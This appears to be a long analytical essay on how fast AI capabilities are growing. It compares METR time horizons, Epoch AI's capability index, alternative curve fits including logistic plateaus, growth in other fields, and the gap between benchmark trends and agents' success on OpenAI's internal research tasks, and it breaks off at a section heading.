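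The two-week pause was probably too short to have a detectable effect. If horizons double every four months, losing two weeks of progress makes the next horizon about 8% shorter. At 14 ECI points a year, it lowers the next score by about half a point. Both differences are well within the usual measurement errors.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October instead of shelving it, the public would probably have seen this gain in two smaller steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra and reports a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

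One company's delay has less effect on the industry's best score, because competitors keep releasing models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, was still ahead after that release. Delays would distort the industry trend more if the leading companies all slowed their releases at the same time, or if the company furthest ahead held back its best model.

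### What outsiders can infer about internal models

A developer's best internal model is normally at least as capable as its best public one, and an estimate of the release delay gives a rough idea of the difference. With a three-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the newest internal model would have a time horizon about 1.7 times as long as the newest public one. This assumes that internal progress has followed the public trend, which is often what people want to find out.

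The slope of the public trend cannot separate capability growth from changes in release delays, because it equals b(1 − d′), where b is the true growth rate and d′ is the rate at which delays change. An apparent doubling time of three months could mean a true three-month doubling time with constant delays, or a true four-month doubling time with delays that shrink by four months a year. Distinguishing these cases requires end-of-training dates or scores for unreleased models.

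Some models are never released. Standart reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, played the main part in the Hugging Face incident. Such a model can cause harm or help developers train the next one without appearing on a public chart.

Developers' risk reports occasionally give information about internal models, but it is usually old. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is nearly one doubling if capability doubles every four months.

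Outside investigators can learn more if a company gives them access. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, and that METR's estimate of the company's recent speed-up was higher than Anthropic's published figure because METR included newer, unreleased models. But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

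In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

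METR was able to publish the approximate months in which Anthropic's three recent internal models finished training. If developers published the same information for every model they released, outsiders could calculate release delays and correct public trends for changes in those delays, without seeing any internal scores or training methods.

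## Whether one doubling time fits the data

Once every model has a score and a date, someone has to draw a line through the points. METR has published doubling times from 89 to 196 days for what is essentially the same chart, and most of the difference comes from how far back the line goes. In January 2026 METR gave these figures, with 95% intervals in brackets where it reported them:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
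|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long trend in the last column uses TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The estimated doubling time depends more on the range of model release dates included than on the task suite. Replacing TH1 with TH1.1 shortens the recent doubling times by about a fifth, while excluding models released before 2024 roughly halves the doubling time on either suite.

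The new suite left the long trend unchanged, probably because of GPT-4's position on it. TH1.1 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4. Those are the earliest points in a window that starts in 2023, so lowering them makes the line steeper. In a window that starts in 2019, they are closer to the middle, where a single point has little effect on the slope. METR notes that the long trend is now slightly less straight.

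On TH1, one doubling time could fit both of the longer windows, since 180 days is well inside both intervals. On TH1.1, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days and the interval for the long TH1 trend starts at 162, so the two narrowly miss overlapping. These intervals are a rough guide, because the two windows share many models. They are also wider than they need to be for comparing two periods on mostly the same tasks.

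### How the start date changes the answer

Time horizons hardly changed during 2023. On TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version has one of 3.6. The doubling time from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, is 151 days. Starting from the November version instead gives 116 days, so leaving out the eight flat months at the start makes progress look 30% faster.

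A short window also gives a less certain slope. If n models are spread evenly over W years, and their horizons scatter around the line by σ doublings, the standard error of the slope is roughly

(σ / W) × √(12 / n)

Halving both the window and the number of models makes the standard error of the growth rate 2.8 times as large. If σ is half a doubling, the usual size of METR's errors, sixteen models over six years give a standard error of 0.07 doublings a year, and eight models over two years give 0.31. For an 89-day doubling time, a range of two standard errors either way, using the 0.31 figure, would be about 77 to 105 days. Errors that the models share, such as a wrong estimate of how long humans take on a group of long tasks, would add to that uncertainty.

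Choosing the start date with the fastest growth after it tends to pick out a moment when scores happened to be low. METR's use of calendar years limits this problem. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report had also already suggested that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Only six models supported that estimate, so the post describes it as "pretty speculative" at the time. Models released afterwards are a fairer test of it than those six.

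Dividing the record into stretches shows when the pace changed. The estimate for GPT-2 comes from TH1 and the others from TH1.1.

| Stretch | Change in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 days |
| GPT-4, March to November 2023 | 3.5 to 3.6 minutes | almost no growth |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.6 to 60 minutes | 117 days |
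| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 60 minutes to at least 16 hours | 102 days or less |

On these figures, horizons have doubled about twice as fast since late 2023 as they did before GPT-4, with little sign of a further change. The last row depends on two uncertain models, but a line fitted to all seven main record-setters from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview gives a similar doubling time of about 110 days. (The seven are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which the fit puts at 16 hours.)

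Part of the 2024 speed-up may come from measuring capability by task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, and models crossed that range between late 2023 and early 2025. This can't explain the whole speed-up, because the recent period lies entirely above 30 minutes, most of the early period lies below 2 minutes, and each doubling outside the 2 to 30 minute range still took about half as long in the recent period as in the early one. That comparison assumes that a doubling from 4 to 8 seconds is about as hard as one from 4 to 8 hours, which is only approximately true even on Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curve.

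### A change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date at which the trend changes slope. Such a curve has the form

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*)

where t* is the breakpoint. The slope is b before it and b + c after it. With scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI put the breakpoint in April 2024 and found that the best score rose 90% faster afterwards. On METR's time horizons, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

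The best ECI score rose from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, or about 8 points a year. It then reached 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 17 points a year. The earlier rate depends heavily on the starting model. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 only three months after GLaM, and measuring from there halves the rate to about 4 points a year. The size of the speed-up is therefore much less certain than the later pace.

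Epoch AI later described the same change using separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It found that from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The two lines need not meet, so the new type of model can bring a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope.

The April breakpoint doesn't rule out reasoning as the cause, even though it comes five months before the first reasoning model. The two parts of the fitted curve have to meet, so the curve can't represent a jump. If Epoch AI's two lines are instead drawn through the middle of each group of scores, they are about five points apart in September 2024. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the other about seven months earlier. A sudden jump in September followed by faster growth could therefore produce a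 fitted breakpoint in the first half of 2024.

But non-reasoning models also began improving faster. Their best score rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by 11 points a year from then to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A single line at 6 points a year hides this change. The scores fit two possible explanations. Developers may have begun training models with more reinforcement learning before they released any as reasoning models, or the better non-reasoning models may have learned from the output of reasoning models.

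Since late 2024, the pace has been fairly even. The best reasoning model's score rose 13.4 points in the 329 days from o1-mini to GPT-5 (14.8 points a year) and 12.5 points in the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (14.9 points a year). The match is partly luck, since starting from o1 in December 2024 would lower the first rate to 11.5. But neither calculation suggests that progress slowed between late 2024 and mid-2026.

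At five ECI points per doubling of the 80% time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling time of 4.3 months. The 6 points a year for non-reasoning models would mean ten months. The index and METR's chart therefore show a broadly similar recent pace, but the date and size of the change in pace differ between them.

### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a breakpoint will always fit past scores at least as well as one without, because it has more freedom to follow them. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore compared curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It used four measures of capability:

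- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1
- a mathematics index, which combines results from several sets of competition and research-level problems
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools

Epoch AI built the mathematics index with the same kind of formula as the ECI and used the same two models to fix its scale. For WeirdML, it first adjusted the results for marks a model could get by guessing and for questions where full marks were impossible.

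It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the time since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | separate a + bt for each type of model | Can jump and change slope with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Can change once |
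| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of the time horizon, the exponential curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

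The piecewise curve included a breakpoint only if that lowered the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each number added to the formula. With 15 models, adding a breakpoint and a second slope would have to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 30% to lower the BIC.

In the main test, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff, predicted all the later scores, and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that every curve started with at least four or five points.

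Epoch AI summarised the errors as a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. If a curve predicts scores of 140 and 142 and the models score 143 and 146, the errors are 3 and 4 points and their root mean square is about 3.5. Epoch AI calculated this for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cutoff. It had decided in advance to use the six-month window as the main test, as a compromise between looking far enough ahead and having enough later data.

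Epoch AI tested how stable each top-ranked curve's position was by leaving out one model at a time, or one block of 10% of the data in the daily versions, and ranking the curves again. It added any curve that beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials to the list of best performers. Epoch AI describes this technique as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration over a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting a separate trend to reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The main conclusions held for all four ways of selecting the data.

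A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. But the data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The fit is therefore weak evidence of steady progress on that benchmark, and even weaker evidence against a general speed-up.

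The three positive results aren't fully independent. They cover many of the same models, and all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. The reasoning split also had an advantage in the test because its predictions used knowledge of which later models would be reasoning models. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers were training models with more reinforcement learning, letting them do more computation per answer, and having them write out their reasoning.

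Of the eight curves, only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can slow down, and none levels off towards a ceiling, so the study did not test whether progress was about to flatten. It is still good evidence that progress was faster after 2024 than before.

### A forecast from February 2025

METR's seven-month doubling time can face the same kind of test. When METR published it in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, with a time horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. With seven months taken as 213 days, the predicted horizon is

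60 × 2^(346/213) ≈ 185 minutes

or 3.1 hours. The 196-day figure that METR calculated later would give 3.4 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, nearly four times the prediction.

The same calculation for the other leading models shows a growing gap. The measured values have 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
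| o3 | 51 | 71 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 102 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 407 | 3.8 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

All five predictions fall below the intervals for their models, though the one for o3 is only just below. An error in the starting point, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would affect all of them. If that horizon were really 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the predictions would be 77% higher and four of them would fall inside the intervals. The prediction for Mythos Preview would still be too low, at 6.7 hours against a lower limit of 8.5 hours.

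The forecast's seven-month pace came from METR's TH1 method, while the measured values come from its replacement, TH1.1. METR also corrected its regularisation in March 2026, after it had published the 60-minute starting point and the first three values in the table. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. These changes are too small to explain a fourfold miss. The largest increase METR listed when it moved to TH1.1 was 55%, for GPT-5, and the March correction lowered recent horizons.

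The change of suite affected when the miss became visible. On TH1, the seven-month line predicts 95 minutes for GPT-5, where METR measured 138, and 136 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, where METR measured 289. Both predictions are well within METR's intervals. In January 2026 METR could still describe the growth it had measured over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend, but a few weeks later, with a new suite and a new model, that description was much harder to defend.

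METR's tentative estimate of three to five months, based on six recent models, forecast the following year better than the estimate based on six years of data. From the same starting point, it predicts 5 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6, and the measured value was 12 hours. A short window will not always forecast better, because it also picks up temporary bursts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

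Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts in January 2026 and by about February felt they were much too conservative. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon, she calculated that the old trend would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview came close to that level in April. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement that followed, including online talk that AI was "taking off".

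One model can't support that conclusion. As Lee reports, METR's David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The case against the seven-month line rests on a run of models that were all above it, and on a separate measure, the ECI. The size of the gap is much less certain. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 is 97 days at the central estimate, but 144 days at the bottom of the interval and 57 days at the top.

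### A curve that levels off

Some researchers think the same data point towards a plateau. The preprint by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. At the inflection point d₀, the horizon reaches half its ceiling, and after that it gains fewer minutes each month. Ge and colleagues found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit would put the inflection point far in the future.

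The two groups got such different answers partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, so their fit depends almost entirely on the latest models. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute is wrong by a factor of 30, but the error is less than a minute and barely affects their fit.

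Measured in minutes, the logistic curve fits very well. Its mean squared error is 27, or a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 340, or about 18 minutes, for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve has fewer parameters and was not fitted to minimise squared error in minutes. They also tested both curves on the same data used to fit them. They present their curve as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

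Later models have exceeded the ceiling of the simple logistic curve. The curve is symmetrical about its inflection point, so its heights at equal distances before and after that point add up to the ceiling. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out 166 days after the inflection point with a horizon of 173 minutes, and o1 came out 183 days before it with a horizon of about 41 minutes. The ceiling must therefore be about 215 minutes, or a little over three and a half hours. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview lie entirely above that. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, although the interval for that model included the ceiling.

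Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which is harder to rule out. It treats capability as the product of a base model and a reasoning component:

h = γ₁ × B(d) × (1 + γ₂ × R(d))

B and R are both logistic curves, and R applies only to reasoning models. On this account, pretraining gains were already fading when reasoning models arrived and kept the total growing. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. If no new source of gains followed, progress would level off.

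The mathematics at the core of this argument is sound. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each component adds to the exponential growth rate until that component levels off, and the product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with evenly spaced inflection points, where the growth rate can only fall as the components level off one by one. Matching the faster growth seen after 2023 requires reasoning to arrive late or improve faster than the base did, and the fuller model allows both.

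The two-part model gives nearly the same projections as METR's old exponential until about July 2026, so it probably shared most of the exponential's error in February, when Opus 4.6's horizon was almost four times the predicted length. The two projections differ mainly in the months since July. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had an ECI in line with the existing trend. In November, Newsroom America reported that METR's updated chart still showed some capabilities improving exponentially, and Kinniment and colleagues describe the improvement as rapid in their title. None of this looks like a plateau, but five months may be too short to notice the slowdown, because a logistic component still grows at half its original exponential rate at the inflection point.

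### Four trajectories through the same results

The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the individual test results on TH1.1 for models up to GPT-5.2. It estimates the horizons and their trend in one step instead of METR's two. It also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, while METR's formula gives them all the same difficulty.

The blogger fitted four curves to the models' ability over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic means growth keeps speeding up, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve rises towards a ceiling. The blogger then scored each curve on how well it predicted individual results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, too little to favour any of them.

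If growth is exponential, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The other paths have no single doubling time. All four agree closely about the past, but they lead to very different dates for reaching long time horizons at 50% success:

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
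| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact. The blogger also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial assumption.

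Thomas Kwa of METR replied that TH1.1 leaves out the early models, and that the full record since 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. The blogger then combined the two suites and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, but the combined data had a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that none of them followed well. The blogger didn't test a line with a breakpoint, because the calculations take too long. Similar fits therefore don't mean that the four curves all fit the whole record well, and Epoch AI's results suggest that a line that changes slope in 2024 would fit better.

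The reanalysis also gives 80% horizons about a tenth as long as a calculation for a typical task would suggest, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. Kwa and a statistician who works with METR agreed that the estimate should account for this spread in difficulty, but thought METR's simpler curve already captures most of it. The statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The choice of method hardly affects the doubling time, because it moves all the horizons up or down together. The blogger estimates that it changes the dates for reaching a given horizon by at most about a year.

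Results from later models barely help distinguish between the three paths without a ceiling. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, a constant doubling time of 4.3 months predicts 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 10.8 hours for Mythos Preview. If the doubling time had already shrunk to 3.5 months, the prediction for Mythos Preview would be 12.7 hours. Both predictions for Mythos Preview fall within its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The saturating path now looks somewhat less likely, because even the bottom of that interval is 1.6 times the estimate for Opus 4.5, but a ceiling far above present models remains possible.

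Measurements should be able to show fairly soon whether the doubling time is steady or shrinking. On the central estimates, the quadratic path reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, ten months before the straight line does. At 4.3 months per doubling, the straight line would be 2.3 doublings behind at that point, a difference of about a factor of five. METR's usual error is a factor of two, so it could tell the two paths apart if it has enough tasks that take people a month or more.

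## Growth on other kinds of task and in real work

The trends described so far come mostly from programming, mathematics and other work that a program can mark. Marcus objects that METR's chart covers only software development, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do most of what people do in 16 hours. His example is watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its main plot points sensibly. There are fewer measurements for other kinds of work, and they give very different growth rates.

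### Growth rates by field

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine other benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. The median doubling time was about 4 months, close to the recent pace on METR's own tasks, but progress was uneven, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 17 months. These figures predate GPT-5, so they don't measure how fast each field is moving now.

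The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks cybersecurity separately. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months. In May 2026 it reported that newer models were above both trends. AISI and METR use different tasks, so fast growth is not limited to one task suite. But like METR's tasks, cyber tasks depend heavily on programming, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked.

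Growth is slower when models can't write out their reasoning. A study from June 2026 had models answer questions directly and found doubling times of 246 days in mathematics and science and 387 days in language and reasoning. This suggests that much of the recent pace comes from models working through problems at length, which fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up with reasoning models. The comparison with METR's results is loose because the tasks also differed.

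| Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks, fastest | 2.5 months | 28× |
| Nine benchmarks, median | 4 months | 8× |
| Nine benchmarks, slowest | 17 months | 1.6× |
| Cyber tasks, first estimate | 8 months | 2.8× |
| Cyber tasks, later estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Mathematics and science, no written reasoning | 246 days | 2.8× |
| Language and reasoning, no written reasoning | 387 days | 1.9× |

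All of these rates are exponential, but over three years the fastest would multiply the horizon by more than 20,000 and the slowest by about four.

### Discoveries and optimisation

Another way to look for faster progress is to count results that people wanted anyway. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a change of pace in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results, but no clear change in optimisation. METR collected the history of records on seven optimisation problems, including data compression, computer chess and the time needed to train a small language model. Language models had contributed to the records on two of the seven, but neither showed a comparable change of pace.

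Programs can check most of these optimisation records automatically, so easy checking is apparently not enough to produce a visible acceleration. People may already have found the easy improvements. Models can also help without changing the overall pace. METR cites a January 2026 paper that reports beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems attempted.

METR tested individual models on one of the seven problems, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It measured each model's expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains as the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The person is better value only above that budget.

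METR estimated that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 each, which by that estimate would pay people for a gain of about 4%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Newer models clearly did better, but we can't calculate a doubling time from these results, because doubling zero never gives $3,300. The human cost is also very uncertain. METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by Claude Opus 4.6.

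### Tasks that require judgement

The judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update are even less like work that a program can mark. According to Newsroom America, METR employees found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show how good the models are now, not how fast they are improving. "Useful to METR" is a high bar, and a model could get much better at designing evaluations before it produced one that METR wanted to use. Scoring each design over several generations of models would show that progress, even while the number of useful designs stayed at zero. Two exercises are also a small sample of the judgement that research requires. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that much more work is needed.

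There is good reason to expect slower progress on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. When a model chooses a research direction, for example, that signal may be vague or take months to arrive. Epoch AI also cautions that progress on tasks with harder-to-verify results may not have sped up as it did in programming and mathematics.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers said they still think they are better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But the models' role may be growing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that the company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For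 GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, for both models.

### OpenAI's record of its own research

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI also reported how often agents completed tasks from its researchers without human intervention. For tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

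OpenAI described its method in more detail in September, when it published an earlier version of these figures. An AI classifier reads records of researchers' sessions with agents, estimates how long a person would have taken and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam, OpenAI updated the method for the November figures, so the two sets of results don't form a single series.

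The September figures also include successes that people had helped with. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI also dropped tasks with uncertain outcomes, so this sample of real work probably contains too few tasks that are hard to judge.

Success depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Task | Completed by agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
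| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Success rates also vary across the broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

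With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve at anything. Suppose they always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks in the last row. If monitoring makes up 10% of requests and these coding tasks make up the rest, the success rate is 30%. If monitoring grows to 40% of requests, the rate rises to 47%.

OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. Its September post shows that researchers used agents mostly for code in January, but by August used them much more for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates. That analysis measured how much text the agents produced, not the number of tasks, so the effect on the November figures is unknown.

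Harder tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within the two-to-four-hour group also became harder, the same success rate would represent a more capable agent. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Someone supervising several agents has less time to step in, which could raise the share of tasks completed without intervention or cause more tasks to fail.

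### Naam's case against the benchmark projections

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

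He compares them with 80% time horizons predicted from ECI scores, which are about 9 hours (33 times the OpenAI figure) and about 6 hours (41 times Google's). He finds a gap of more than 100-fold for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Its forecasts have since been revised.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

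These are separate claims. A gap in level means that horizons in real work are shorter than on benchmarks at the same date. A gap in growth rate means that they also take longer to double. If the benchmark horizon is G₀ times as long as the real-work horizon today, then after t months the ratio is

G(t) = G₀ × 2^(t/T_b − t/T_r)

where T_b and T_r are the doubling times on benchmarks and in real work. If the two are equal, the ratio never changes, and real work simply follows the benchmarks after a delay. The table starts from Naam's 33-fold gap and assumes that benchmark horizons double every four months.

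| Doubling time in real work | Gap after one year | Time for real work to reach today's 9-hour prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33× | 1.7 years |
| 8 months | 93× | 3.4 years |
| 19 months | 170× | 8 years |

A large gap in level with equal growth would delay the projections by less than two years. Slower growth would undermine them much more.

### How large the gap in level is

Some of the 33-fold gap probably comes from different definitions of task length, because the people METR times are new to the project. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier measures task length by an experienced insider's time, a 16-minute task could be up to 160 minutes long on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to about threefold, or less than two doublings. This correction doesn't apply if the classifier uses an outsider's time.

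Time horizons also differ in length between benchmarks. By early 2026, horizons on WeirdML had doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, but were almost four times as long as METR's. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives some reasons why the two might differ. WeirdML's human times are a language model's estimates for a typical AI researcher working without AI help. METR timed real people and let them use language models on some of its longest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler found a similar pattern within METR's data, where errors in human times affected the horizons far more than the doubling time.

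The comparison also relies on converting ECI scores into hours. METR's chart allows a comparison without that conversion: the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, or 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. This is less exact in one respect, because it compares an Anthropic model tested in the spring with OpenAI's agents in October.

Results at high success thresholds are also sensitive to faulty tasks. If 10% of requests are too ambiguous for anyone to complete, an agent must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and says that other reasonable adjustments leave his conclusions much the same.

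Even with generous corrections, a gap is likely to remain. Mistakes often have consequences in real work, but they do in very few of METR's tasks, according to METR's own list, quoted by Witkin. A mistake in launching a training run can waste a lot of computing time, which may be one reason agents do much worse at launching runs than at monitoring them. Lee adds that goals at work may change during a project and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

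### Whether real work is improving more slowly

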